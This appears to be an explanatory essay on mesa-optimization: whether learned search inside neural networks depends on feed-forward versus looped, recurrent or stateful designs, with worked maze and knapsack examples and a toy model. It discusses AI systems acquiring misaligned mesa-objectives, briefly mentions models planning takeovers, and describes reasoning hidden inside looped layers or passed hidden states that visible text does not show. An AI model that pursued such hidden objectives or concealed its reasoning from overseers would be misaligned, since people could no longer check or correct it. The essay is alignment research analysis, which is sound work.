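# How far conclusions about mesa-optimization depend on model architecture

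## Mesa-optimization and the parts of a model's design that bear on it

Mesa-optimization is optimization that a trained machine-learning model carries out while it runs, as distinct from the training that produced it. Chess software that a programmer wrote to compare moves is an ordinary optimizer, but a neural network that learned to compare moves during training, without being programmed to, would be mesa-optimizing. AI safety researchers study this possibility because a model that searches among plans must rank them by some standard, and training may give it a different standard from the one its developers intended.

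Much of the debate concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which usually puts its input through a fixed series of processing steps once for every word or piece of a word that it produces. If someone takes such a network apart and shows that it chooses its outputs by learned shortcuts, without comparing options one by one, the finding might not hold for a network that repeats its steps many times before each word, or for one that keeps learning while people use it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes claims of this sort about present networks but warns that the arguments need rethinking if designs change fundamentally. The issue is current, since Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported in September that OpenAI had built part of its new frontier model, GPT-6 Astra,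 as a looped transformer, which runs some of the steps several times for each word.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The vocabulary of mesa-optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training meets this definition because gradient descent, the usual training method, searches through possible settings of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, for settings that do well on a score the developers chose. The training process is the base optimizer, and its score is the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and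 the standard by which it ranks options is the mesa-objective. According to the paper, *mesa* is Greek for "below" and the opposite of *meta*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not a separate agent inside it.

Developers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training adjusts a network based on its outputs, so it doesn't rule out any mesa-objective that produces good outputs on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues cautiously compare this to biological evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced humans, who make their own plans and sometimes decide not to have children.

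Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it, so behaviour alone can't settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Evan Hubinger discussed a less trivial case on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, looked as if it was trying to win, but he guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics with little search among them. He could only guess because nobody had the tools to look inside and check. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also notes that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so some networks will be hard to classify even for someone who can see how they work.

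### Two ways through a maze

In the maze below, S marks the start, E the exit and # a wall. Each step moves one cell up, down, left or right.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  .  #  E
```

One solver numbers cells outward from the start. It marks the start 0 and every open cell next to it 1. It then marks every unmarked open cell next to a 1 as 2, and continues this way until it reaches the exit.

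```
2  3  4  5  6  7
1  #  #  #  #  8
0  1  2  3  #  9
```

The exit receives a 9, so the shortest route takes nine steps, and the solver recovers the route by following the numbers down from the exit. If R(k) is the set of cells reached after k rounds, then R(k+1) is R(k) plus every open cell next to it. This rule finds the exit of any solvable maze, as long as the solver can keep applying it. This is clean search, because *Clarifying mesa-optimization* counts a procedure as clean if it would be easy to write as a computer program, or if it "applies the same simple step over and over again".

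The other solver has seen thousands of mazes in training and relies on familiar patterns. Suppose that in most of those mazes, an open corridor pointing straight at the exit led there. The solver therefore answers "go right" immediately, which is wrong in this maze because the corridor hits a wall after three cells and the correct route starts by going up. A heuristic is a learned shortcut like this one, which usually gives a good answer without comparing the options one by one. With enough heuristics, a solver might get nearly every ordinary maze right with a fraction of the computation.

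Solvers can also mix the two, as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* illustrates with chess. A grandmaster with one second to move relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. With more time, the same player looks a few moves ahead, but ignores most continuations without examining them and skips over sequences they know by heart. A comparable maze solver would spread cell by cell but skip any side passage that looks like a dead end.

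The two pure solvers also differ in where an objective could be found. The spreading solver needs a test for when to stop, such as "is this cell the exit?", and that test is its mesa-objective. The test can be the wrong one, as in Hubinger's example on AXRP. Every training maze has a green arrow at its end, so a solver that tests "does this cell hold a green arrow?" gets a perfect score in training. If the arrow is in the middle of a larger maze, the same competent search leads to the arrow instead of the end. The pattern-matching solver has no such test. Training shaped its shortcuts to lead toward exits, but nothing in it ranks routes. As long as new mazes resemble the training mazes, an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell which of these solvers produced them.

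### Layers, forward passes and backward passes

A neural network holds information as long lists of numbers and transforms them in stages called layers, each with its own weights. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into such a list. Every layer has two components. The first, attention, lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, some more heavily than others. The second processes each position separately. Each component adds its result to the list it received instead of overwriting it, so a component that computes f(x) from the list x outputs x + f(x). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An early layer can leave a partial result there for a later layer to use. In the maze, one layer could mark the cells next to the start, and the following layer could read those marks and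 add the next ones.

The 2019 definition is hard to apply even to attention alone. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that attention could be called search because it scans many inputs and reweighs them, but treats that reading as unhelpful.

A forward pass is one run of an input through the layers to an output. A feed-forward network runs a fixed sequence of layers once per output, and an ordinary transformer does this for each token it produces. If each layer of a six-layer transformer performs one round of spreading, a single forward pass marks the cells numbered up to 6 and stops three cells short of the exit. Because every layer has its own weights, training would also have had to build the same rule six times. Real layers need not divide the work this evenly, and one layer might perform more than one round.

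The backward pass is part of training. After a forward pass, the training program measures the error of the output. It then works back through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight and repeats the process on further examples. After training, an ordinary model runs only forward passes, and its weights stay fixed.

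A language model does have one way to continue a computation past its last layer, which is to emit a token, append it to its input and run again. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation, so models write intermediate results on a scratchpad and feed them back in. This written reasoning is the model's chain of thought. The six-layer transformer could write out the cells it has reached and continue from them in later passes, leaving a list that a person can read.

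### Four changes of design

Each of the following changes relaxes something that the ordinary transformer keeps fixed. A single system can combine several of them.

#### Running layers repeatedly for each token

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results back through the same layers before it outputs a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes a small language model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its stack of 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer applications. During training, gradients flow back through both rounds, so the same weights have to work for both. Other looped models vary the number of rounds. Some have a small learned component that decides when to stop processing each token. A research model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with the number of rounds sampled at random, and users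 can set it to 8, 32 or 64 when they run the model.

In the maze, looping the six layers twice gives twelve rounds of spreading, more than the nine needed to reach the exit, and training doesn't have to build any more layers. Even a single layer that has learned the spreading rule would be enough if the model applied it nine times. These rounds produce no text, so looping can increase what Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* treats as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a human-readable step.

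#### Passing a hidden state between tokens

A hidden state is a list of numbers that a network computes internally and does not output. At each step, a classic recurrent neural network applies the same weights to the next token and the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state. It therefore repeats computation along the text, whereas a looped transformer repeats it in depth, on the same token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) distinguishes the two because a classic recurrent network can accumulate a hidden state over an entire text, while a looped transformer passes nothing between tokens beyond what an ordinary transformer passes.

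In an ordinary transformer, later tokens can attend to earlier ones, but attention in each layer reads only the states that earlier positions had on entering that same layer. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the emitted token, which carries very little information. An experimental transformer from August 2026, which Raschka also describes, removes this restriction by blending the previous token's final hidden state into the input for the next forward pass.

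With that link, the six-layer solver could mark cells up to 6 while producing one token, pass on the unfinished marking as numbers, and reach the exit while producing the next token. The visible text could be about anything.

#### Wrapping the network in a search program

Here the programmers write the search and the network only guides it. Hubinger and colleagues cite the strongest systems for Go, chess and shogi at the time, which used Monte Carlo tree search with learned heuristics. The program keeps a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a promising branch to its end, uses the network to evaluate the position there and suggest moves, and then updates its estimates back up the branch. After many rounds, it plays the move best supported by the search.

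A maze version would keep a list of reached cells and use the network to score how promising each one looks. At first the scores favour the corridor that points towards the exit. The corridor ends after three cells, so the program returns to the next-best cell on its list and finds the upper route despite the misleading scores. The whole system searches by design, but the network inside it may consist only of heuristics.

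A model can also search without an outside program. TreeQN, a game-playing design that the 2019 paper cites, has a tree search built into the network's computation. A language model can write out several routes in its chain of thought and choose among them. Both methods, like search by an outside program, are forms of test-time search, the comparison of many candidate answers, moves or plans when the model is in use.

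#### Letting weights change during use

The last change is to let learning continue once the model is in use. In online learning, developers keep training a model on new data as it arrives. In test-time training, the system updates some of its weights while it processes a single input. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered a related design, a network that stores information from one episode of a task to the next, and called it completely hypothetical at the time.

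Suppose the pattern-matching solver takes the corridor and hits the wall. A gradient step then lowers the score its weights assign to corridors of that shape, and on the next attempt the solver turns upward. It has found the route without marking any cells. The comparison between routes happened across attempts, through changes to the weights that remain when the solver starts another maze. The 2019 vocabulary fits this case awkwardly because it places the base optimizer's work before the model's own, and this solver does both at once.

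## The view that the conclusions are tied to feed-forward networks

Marius Hobbhahn and Pierre Peigné think their conclusions in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (March 2023) depend on a network's architecture. They write about transformers and convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition. At first they expected a network that optimizes to contain a mathematically tidy procedure, such as Monte Carlo tree search or an internal copy of gradient descent. They later came to expect a stack of heuristics that borrows pieces from several such procedures, mainly because a feed-forward network has little room for anything else.

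### Why a forward pass favours heuristics

Hobbhahn and Peigné argue that training on most tasks puts no pressure on a network to rediscover a human-designed search algorithm, because the network can do well without open-ended search. Where some search would help, they expect complicated heuristics to approximate the result of a bounded search closely enough.

A forward pass also has a fixed number of steps. Suppose, generously, that each layer of a 50-layer network could carry out one full step of tree search and so examine one continuation. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, the network would run out of layers before it had examined two continuations of each move. It would probably play better if it used those layers for 50 stages of learned pattern recognition on the whole board. For similar reasons, Hobbhahn and Peigné think transformers very likely can't run a variable-length search,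 which would go deeper in positions where that was necessary.

Clean search also takes many weights in a feed-forward network, because the network needs a separate copy of the search step for each time it uses it. If one step takes w weights, k steps take k × w, while a network that could loop would need only w for any number of steps. The extra copies take up weights that could have held something more useful.

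The remaining consideration is superposition, in which features share neurons, so a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A network can use this to carry out several steps at once, or to store highly compressed shortcuts that fail in a few unusual cases. Hobbhahn and Peigné regard a clean algorithm as a poor use of the network's capacity because it does only one simple thing at a time, even though it handles every case.

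They leave open the possibility that a forward pass contains some search. Attention can narrow a large set of options to a small one for later components to work on. Since the residual stream keeps a running record, a network could simulate several actions in its early layers and evaluate them in later ones, with different heuristics at each stage. To show how much one pass can achieve, they cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a network with tree search. They say that without the tree search it has an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3055, which they put above the best human players. They add that this isn't evidence of mesa-optimization, since the network could be simulating moves or could have heuristics good enough to make simulation unnecessary.

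The example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move illustrates the argument. The second corresponds to a forward pass, and the grandmaster's years of practice correspond to training. A strong move therefore shows that optimization happened at some point, but not that it happened during that second.

### What Hobbhahn and Peigné conclude

If this is right, researchers who look inside a network for "the optimizer module" won't find one, because the heuristics are spread through the network. A pattern that looks like search in one setting may be missing in another. Mesa-optimization would also develop gradually. On Hobbhahn and Peigné's account, GPT-2 does a little, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 more again, though none did it well enough for meaningful long-term planning when they wrote. They hoped this gradual growth would give researchers time to study it and perhaps derive scaling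 laws, but they allowed that behaviour could still change sharply. They suggest that studying how small networks play chess might reveal as little about how future models plan takeovers as studying babies' hand movements would about how adults plan to take over the world.

The post doesn't match each conclusion to a premise, but the reasoning implies roughly the following pairing.

| Conclusion about inner optimization | Premises behind it | Which of these are facts about architecture |
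|---|---|---|
| It is a messy mix of heuristics | Few tasks need open-ended search; a forward pass has few steps; superposition rewards shortcuts; layers can't reuse a module | Few steps; no reuse |
| It has no separable module | Superposition rewards shortcuts; layers can't reuse a module | No reuse |
| It varies with context | Few tasks need open-ended search; layers can't reuse a module | No reuse |
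| It already exists in weak form | Attention and the residual stream allow search of limited depth | Attention; residual stream |
| It grows gradually | Heuristics accumulate, so no single mechanism has to appear | Few steps; no reuse |
| Toy models reveal little about it | Heuristics are messy and vary with context | Few steps; no reuse |

Superposition is not in the table's last column because it concerns how networks store information, and the argument does not limit it to feed-forward networks.

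Hobbhahn and Peigné are mostly concerned with optimization that could produce long-term plans with catastrophic results, and they place the relevant abilities on a spectrum. The low end is a language model with a long context that reasons step by step in text. The middle is a model with a powerful memory and a scratchpad. The high end is a hypothetical system that simulates large parts of the world, including how many people would react to a political event, and picks the plan whose simulated outcome scores highest. Even the low end involves many forward passes. The case for heuristics concerns what fits into a single pass, so it doesn't limit what a system can plan by running the network repeatedly.

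### The predictions

Hobbhahn and Peigné offer several predictions that experiments could refute. The most precise concerns the knapsack problem, in which a solver chooses items that fit within a weight limit and have the highest total value. Dynamic programming solves it exactly by working up from small limits to large ones. If the solver may take any item repeatedly, and f(c) is the best value possible within limit c, then f(0) = 0 and

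f(c) = the larger of 0 and the best v + f(c − w), over all items with value v and weight w ≤ c.

Suppose one kind of item has weight 2 and value 3, and another has weight 3 and value 5. For weight limits from 1 to 7, the rule gives values of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11. The value of 11 comes from two light items and one heavy one. A faster heuristic, which always takes the item with the most value per unit of weight, would pick two heavy items and have no room for a third item, giving a value of 10, just short of the 11.

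Hobbhahn and Peigné predict that networks trained on small knapsack problems will learn neither this method nor the recursive one, but will use heuristics that share some aspects of the exact procedure. They expect the same of networks trained to solve mazes or play chess.

For general-purpose models such as GPT-3, they predict that playing chess doesn't involve calling an internal optimizer, and that most moves come from refined heuristics learned from the training data. If so, the model would use different circuits, meaning different parts of its internal computation, to suggest a Go move and a chess move, even though tree search could handle both games. They propose running the model's circuits on symmetrical settings to see whether and where the circuits diverge. A single circuit that served both games would count heavily against their view, because it would look like the general search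 tool they don't expect to find.

### The two caveats

Hobbhahn and Peigné write that "all of the above arguments have to be rethought" if architectures change fundamentally, "e.g. with more recurrence". Near the end they add that many of their considerations depend on future architectures resembling current ones in core ways, such as having "a distinction between forward and backward pass".

The caveat about recurrence makes sense because a recurrent network can reuse a module and, with enough rounds, has enough steps for search. But it is too strong to say that all the conclusions depend on the network being feed-forward. Recurrence doesn't change whether ordinary tasks call for open-ended search, and a recurrent network can presumably still pack many features into the same neurons. Recurrence therefore removes two obstacles to clean search but doesn't add any training pressure toward it.

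They do not explain the caveat about forward and backward passes, and none of their premises mentions the backward pass. One possible reason for the caveat is that the grandmaster picture needs a period of learning that ends before play begins. If a model kept changing its weights while in use, some of the optimization could happen in those changes, and inspecting only the forward pass would miss it. This is a guess at what they meant.

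### What readers objected to

One reader commented on the post that the point about superposition was inconsistent. The reader argued that if superposition lets a layer do so much at once, a network has room for a copy of the search step in every layer, particularly if a general search process would reduce errors on a wide variety of tasks. One author replied that these would still be copies and that using the space for something else seemed more efficient, but was "very uncertain about this argument". The question remains open because neither side had measured how much space a copy takes or how much a general search step would save elsewhere.

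The same reader thought the knapsack prediction depended on the size of the problem. A network with more layers than the maximum weight could fill in one value of f per layer, and the reader would expect it to learn the exact algorithm. With fewer layers, the reader wouldn't be surprised by an approximate version of dynamic programming. The reader still agreed that bounded depth makes general optimization hard for a transformer. The author planned to look into the problem and said finding the exact algorithm would change their view "quite a bit".

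This objection seems stronger than the one about superposition because it compares the number of steps a problem needs with the number of layers available, rather than treating architecture as a yes-or-no question. If the objection is right, a deep enough feed-forward network could run a clean algorithm on small problems, and adding ordinary layers would have some of the effect that the caveat attributes to recurrence.

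Readers also pointed to research on learning from examples in a prompt, including *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), as a sign that transformers already run a clean optimizer. The author had taken those papers as "more of an initial hypothesis than an actual finding". Experiments will have to settle that dispute.

Another reader accepted most of the post but expected networks to contain general-purpose problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network could call on, even if those circuits looked nothing like Monte Carlo tree search. The author was unsure what to expect and asked for falsifiable predictions about such circuits. The reader advised starting with toy models if nobody knows how to study the real case, and the author agreed that they are better than nothing. The author had trained some small networks in the hope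 of finding evidence against the heuristics view, but hadn't yet found time to interpret them.

### Related arguments about copying and compute

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) had raised the copying problem four months earlier. It points out that information in a transformer only moves upward through the layers, which strictly limits the number of serial steps behind each prediction. To run a search that scores candidates several times, a transformer would need to learn the evaluation function separately for each use, so a search that is short in a programming language becomes long in a transformer's weights. NicholasKees is Nicholas Dupuis, whom Hobbhahn and Peigné thank for feedback.

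However, NicholasKees and janus are less sure that the result is a bag of heuristics, because search need not list candidates one at a time. They count reducing 2^N candidates to one as N bits of optimization, and much of that reduction can come from describing the problem better. Chess masters remember a common group of pawns as a single unit, an advantage that vanishes on random boards. They can also look for threats, each of which rules out every plan that fails to deal with it. If each step could halve the remaining options, 20 steps would pick one candidate out of about a million. A small number of layers is therefore stronger evidence against long enumeration than against search in general. Such a search would be hard to recognize, though, because its intermediate states might be threats or groups of pieces rather than complete moves.

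Researchers also differ on how likely a search module is. NicholasKees and janus reason that a system whose parts interact through few connections is less likely to break when one part changes, so gradient descent might favour modules. A search that breaks a problem into subproblems would also benefit from taking its target as an input, since each subproblem has its own target. The two treat this reasoning as a place to start looking. Hobbhahn and Peigné, who build on their point about compression, expect the exploration to be messy as well, which makes such a module less likely.

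Hudson (2024) argues in *Searching for Searching for Search* that because a forward pass has few steps, a network has to approximate any search of unbounded length with a series of heuristics. A definition of search broad enough to cover all of these would be too broad to guide an investigation. He therefore doubts that looking for a complete search process is worth the effort, and suggests that researchers who do pursue it look for narrower steps, such as scoring or modifying an option.

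*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an essay posted unfinished in 2025, raises the separate difficulty of how training would produce the copies. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight alone. The essay argues that it would be a large coincidence if many layers independently arrived at matching pieces of one loop. This argument does not apply to recurrent networks, and the author admits that networks with loops "scare me a bit more".

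The author withdrew this argument after reading about gradient descent inside transformers, then reinstated it because the result came from a simplified one-layer model trained on very particular problems. But readers had meanwhile pointed out that attention is already close to a gradient step, so layers wouldn't have to discover one from scratch, and that training will reinforce any layer whose step reduces the error, whether or not other layers do something similar. Several layers learning the same step is less of a coincidence when each copy helps by itself. In a maze, for example, one more layer of spreading solves the mazes whose exits lie one cell further away. The coincidence remains large for an algorithm that gives no benefit until all its parts are in place.

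Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues against inner search on computational grounds. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favours compact policies and that a search procedure is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Vendrov replies that short programs are often very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program and among the least efficient. Human programmers accept some slowness because their time costs more than the computer's. In Vendrov's illustration, gradient descent instead looks for the best approximate solution that uses at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Resources used to compare candidates are unavailable for running a better policy directly.

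Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating candidates and returning the best. His argument doesn't exclude other goal-directed mechanisms, such as a thermostat that compares the current temperature with a target. He also allows an exception for settings with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where shortcuts don't work and search takes relatively little computation. He is unsure about the network inside AlphaZero, a game-playing program. He expects that it doesn't search, but it learns by imitating the results of a search and might fail in similar ways.

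John Wentworth disagreed with the definition of search. In the comments, he described search as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. People do this mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and they evaluate few complete solutions. Vendrov called that kind of reasoning "not very search-like", so much of their disagreement is about which mechanisms count as search. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), published the same month, gives reasons to expect general-purpose search in trained networks. Vendrov summarizes them as follows: some heuristics work across many problems, and search is recursive, in that solving one problem involves solving smaller ones.

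Recurrence affects the argument from computation less than the argument from copying. A looped network can repeat a search step without storing another copy of it, but each round still takes time it could use to refine a direct answer. Vendrov's trade-off therefore remains when the number of rounds is fixed. It weakens when a model can add rounds for hard inputs, because a longer search no longer has to displace other work.

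## The view that the task drives mesa-optimization and architecture shifts the odds

Hobbhahn and Peigné reason from what fits inside a forward pass, whereas "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, starts from the task. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether it is better to do the optimizing once, during training, or each time the trained model runs, and they treat architecture as one factor that makes the second option easier or harder. They too thought that many networks of their day were probably collections of heuristics, but their reason was that developers used far more computing power to train a model than to run it, which let gradient descent do most of the optimizing in advance. If that is the reason, a more demanding task could produce a mesa-optimizer without any change of architecture.

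### Why varied tasks reward search

A few simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it doesn't need search. Chess branches so widely that a player keeps meeting new positions. Learned heuristics have to work in all of them, while a search only has to find a good move in the current position. Search also adapts to a new situation immediately, whereas training can correct a model only after it has acted. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in tree search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

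Search can also be a short description of complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour simple models. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and the list doubles in length if the maze does, while the rule "spread to every open neighbouring cell" stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even when it uses only one. Vendrov attacks this argument, though Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipate his point about slow programs, since they expect any penalty on running time to make search less likely.

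These two arguments depend on different properties of the task. Search has the greatest advantage over ready-made heuristics when the instances have little in common, but compression needs some common structure, so a classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress. Chess meets both conditions because its positions differ in detail, but the same procedure, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them.

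A system that predicts people, such as a language model, may have to reason about optimization because people choose among plans, and it could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also published this part of the paper as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where a reader pointed out that reasoning about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. The reader thought arithmetic was a closer comparison, though the machinery for thinking about arithmetic may still differ from the machinery for doing it. Another participant explained the paper's argument but also called it speculative.

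### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues, like NicholasKees and janus, measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. It isn't obvious how this applies to gradient descent, which doesn't visibly halve anything. One commenter suggested counting the weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,024 does, training has supplied 10 bits of optimization.

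Now suppose a task comes in N different instances, and each needs a completely different policy, or rule for choosing actions. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on making the model able to do x bits of optimization whenever it runs, and the rest on tuning heuristics. The tuning has to be spread over all N instances, but the model can apply its x bits in full to whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore receives

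(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, subject to f(x) being no greater than P.

The paper leaves f unspecified. As an illustration, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of run-time optimization uses more of P than the last. Each extra bit then adds one bit at run time and removes about 2x/N bits of tuning, so the gain and loss are equal at x = N/2. The best x rises with N until x² equals P, at about x = 31.6, which happens when N is slightly above 63.

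Architecture can be represented as a maximum on x. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that x has a maximum because a trained model has limited computing power when it runs. The table compares the results with no maximum and with a maximum of 8 bits.

| N | Best x, no ceiling | Bits per instance | Best x, ceiling of 8 | Bits per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 251 | 2 | 251 |
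| 16 | 8 | 66.5 | 8 | 66.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 8 | 31.4 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 8 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 8 | 8.9 |

With the ceiling in place, x stays at 8 for every N above 16. A researcher who compared networks of this design on tasks with N = 40 and N = 1,000 would find the same amount of search in both, and might conclude that variety makes no difference. Lifting the ceiling would change that result, but it would have no effect below N = 16, where training wasn't using all the run-time optimization available. An experiment on a simple task could therefore find no more search in a recurrent network than in a feed-forward one, but that result would be weak evidence about a varied task.

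### How far the toy model can be trusted

Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. One is that f doesn't depend on N, which they defended by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A reader replied that this is true only of idealized optimizers with unlimited computing power, and that a practical search needs knowledge of its domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general, but easy if the connections are one-way and never form a loop. One author conceded that f varies, but expected tasks to differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to learn to do a given amount of it. The paper now claims only that f is relatively independent of the environment.

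The conclusion that variety favours search requires f(x), the amount of the budget used in learning to search, to grow much more slowly than N. If f(x) = Nx²/16, the N cancels out, and the best x is 8 at every level of variety up to N = 250. Beyond that the budget runs short, and the best x falls to 4 at N = 1,000. If f(x) grows only with the square root of N, as in f(x) = √N × x², the best x does rise with variety, but it reaches just 5 at N = 100, compared with 31.6 in the original version.

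The assumption that every instance needs its own policy looks even weaker. GPT-2 did well on many tasks using one policy for predicting text, and a reader took this to show the opposite effect, in which more tasks make shared training more worthwhile. The formula can accommodate this objection if N counts distinct policies instead of instances. If 1,000 instances fall into 10 groups that each share a policy, the best x is 5, and training supplies 97.5 of the 102.5 bits. But Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. For a task as broad as predicting text, the model yields no definite result until someone decides how to count N.

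The formula also gives a bit of search the same value as a bit of tuning. As another comment pointed out, search generalizes well only if the system can work out which options it has, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero received the rules of its games and could simulate moves perfectly. The successful systems for Dota 2 and StarCraft had no such simulator, and their developers left most of the optimization to training. If errors about consequences halve the value of run-time optimization, the best x in the example falls from N/2 to N/4.

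The same critic thought that a large enough network with enough training could play chess well on heuristics alone, and that enlarging a network that did search might make the search disappear. In the toy model, by contrast, more training never lowers the best x, but it can make search a minor contributor. At N = 40, search provides 20 of the 35 bits when P = 1000 and 20 of 260 when P is ten times larger. One of the authors also thought heuristics could go quite far, but expected performance to keep improving as a system did more optimization. This author recalled that AlphaZero's chess network without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman, and suspected that the network already did some search internally.

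Another reader proposed a game with no patterns for heuristics to exploit. On each of ten turns, a player adds A or B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the result into a new string that looks random. In the solo version, which starts from a random string, the player wins if the final string begins with a 1 when written in binary. A player who never looks ahead should win about half the time. Trying both letters on the last turn raises this to about 75%, and trying all four combinations on the last two turns raises it to about 94%. The defender of heuristics accepted the example but said their claim was about "realistic" tasks, a term they couldn't yet define. This game comes close to the toy model's assumption of completely distinct instances, and tic-tac-toe is far from it, so the dispute is largely about where ordinary tasks lie between them.

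### How features of architecture change the odds

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several features of a training setup that could make mesa-optimization more or less likely for a given task. In the toy model, most of these features would affect the ceiling or the cost f.

#### Reachability

Gradient descent can reach a search procedure only if results improve at almost every step along the way. Such a path may not exist if much of the procedure has to be in place before it helps. In the worked example, suppose that building any search required 225 bits on top of x². Search would then improve results only once N passed 30, at which point the best x would jump from 0 to 15.

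The paper doesn't apply this point to particular architectures, but some predictions follow. A recurrent network should have an easier path, since it needs only one copy of the search step. A network with memory across episodes might have a harder one, since storing information brings no benefit until the network has also learned to use it. A network with built-in tree search doesn't have to discover search and can improve gradually at judging positions.

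#### Algorithmic range

The algorithmic range of an architecture is the set of algorithms that training could find in it. The final paper calls this "model capacity", but the older term better distinguishes the variety of algorithms from size. A table that learns a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however much information it holds. If something in training favours mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues expect them to be more likely in recurrent networks and in neural Turing machines, which add a memory that the network can read from and write to. Memory across episodes should widen the range further. Built-in tree search guarantees that the whole system can search, but does not determine what the network inside it can do.

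This is a claim about likelihood, and it doesn't make recurrence a requirement. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Hubinger guessed that even a simple feed-forward network could implement a bare-bones search, using some layers to generate possibilities and others to refine them. He thought this would be easier in a recurrent network, which can work on a plan over time. Hobbhahn and Peigné also allow for limited search within one pass, so the two views differ more about how strongly training would favour search than about whether it is possible.

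#### Inductive biases

Many networks can fit the same training data, and the inductive biases of a training process determine which of them it tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues predict that a bias toward short descriptions favours mesa-optimization, while a bias toward fast computation works against it. Hubinger illustrated the difference on AXRP by comparing a search with a lookup table that lists the choice the search would make in every situation. The search takes little space to describe but has to generate and compare options each time, while the table is huge but gives its answer quickly.

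In recurrent networks, these biases have opposite effects. Reusing weights limits how much a network can store, and the paper counts weight-sharing among the constraints that favour simple solutions. But each extra round takes time, so penalizing extra rounds pushes training back toward heuristics. Hubinger agreed that selecting for shallow networks would have a similar effect, because a wide layer can do many calculations at once while a search needs sequential steps. Memory across episodes could also reduce search if the model stores answers to recurring problems and looks them up later. Built-in tree search reduces what the network has to learn but slows the whole system.

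In the same spirit, the paper conjectures that the smallest or shallowest circuit of simple logical operations that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. By 2020, forum participants had proposed counterexamples, including one in which the circuit simulates another agent that searches.

It is also unclear which biases real training has. Hubinger said on AXRP that he didn't know how simple search is by the standards of actual neural networks. He suspected that more training computation makes mesa-optimization more likely, nearly the opposite of the critic's view that more training would let heuristics replace search. His reason was double descent, in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise as it overfits, and then fall again if training continues after it fits the training data perfectly. One explanation is that the extra training selects a simpler solution among those that fit,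 and Hubinger thinks the simpler solution is more likely to search. He added that developers generally don't train that far.

#### Statefulness

A stateful model can save information and return to it later, as a recurrent network does with its hidden state. Hubinger and colleagues predict that this favours mesa-optimization, because the model no longer has to finish a computation before producing an output. In the toy model, statefulness raises the ceiling on x, so it should have the largest effect on varied tasks.

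The same reasoning applies to memory that lasts from one episode to the next. It would let a model keep learning for much longer, so the paper treats it as a more extreme case than ordinary recurrence. Researchers have begun to build versions of it since 2019. Statefulness gives no separate reason to expect a network inside a built-in tree search to run a search of its own, because the surrounding program keeps the record of positions and the network may evaluate each one without remembering the others.

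#### Hard-coded optimization

Hubinger and colleagues predict that a built-in search might reduce the benefit of mesa-optimization, since the system already does some of the necessary work.

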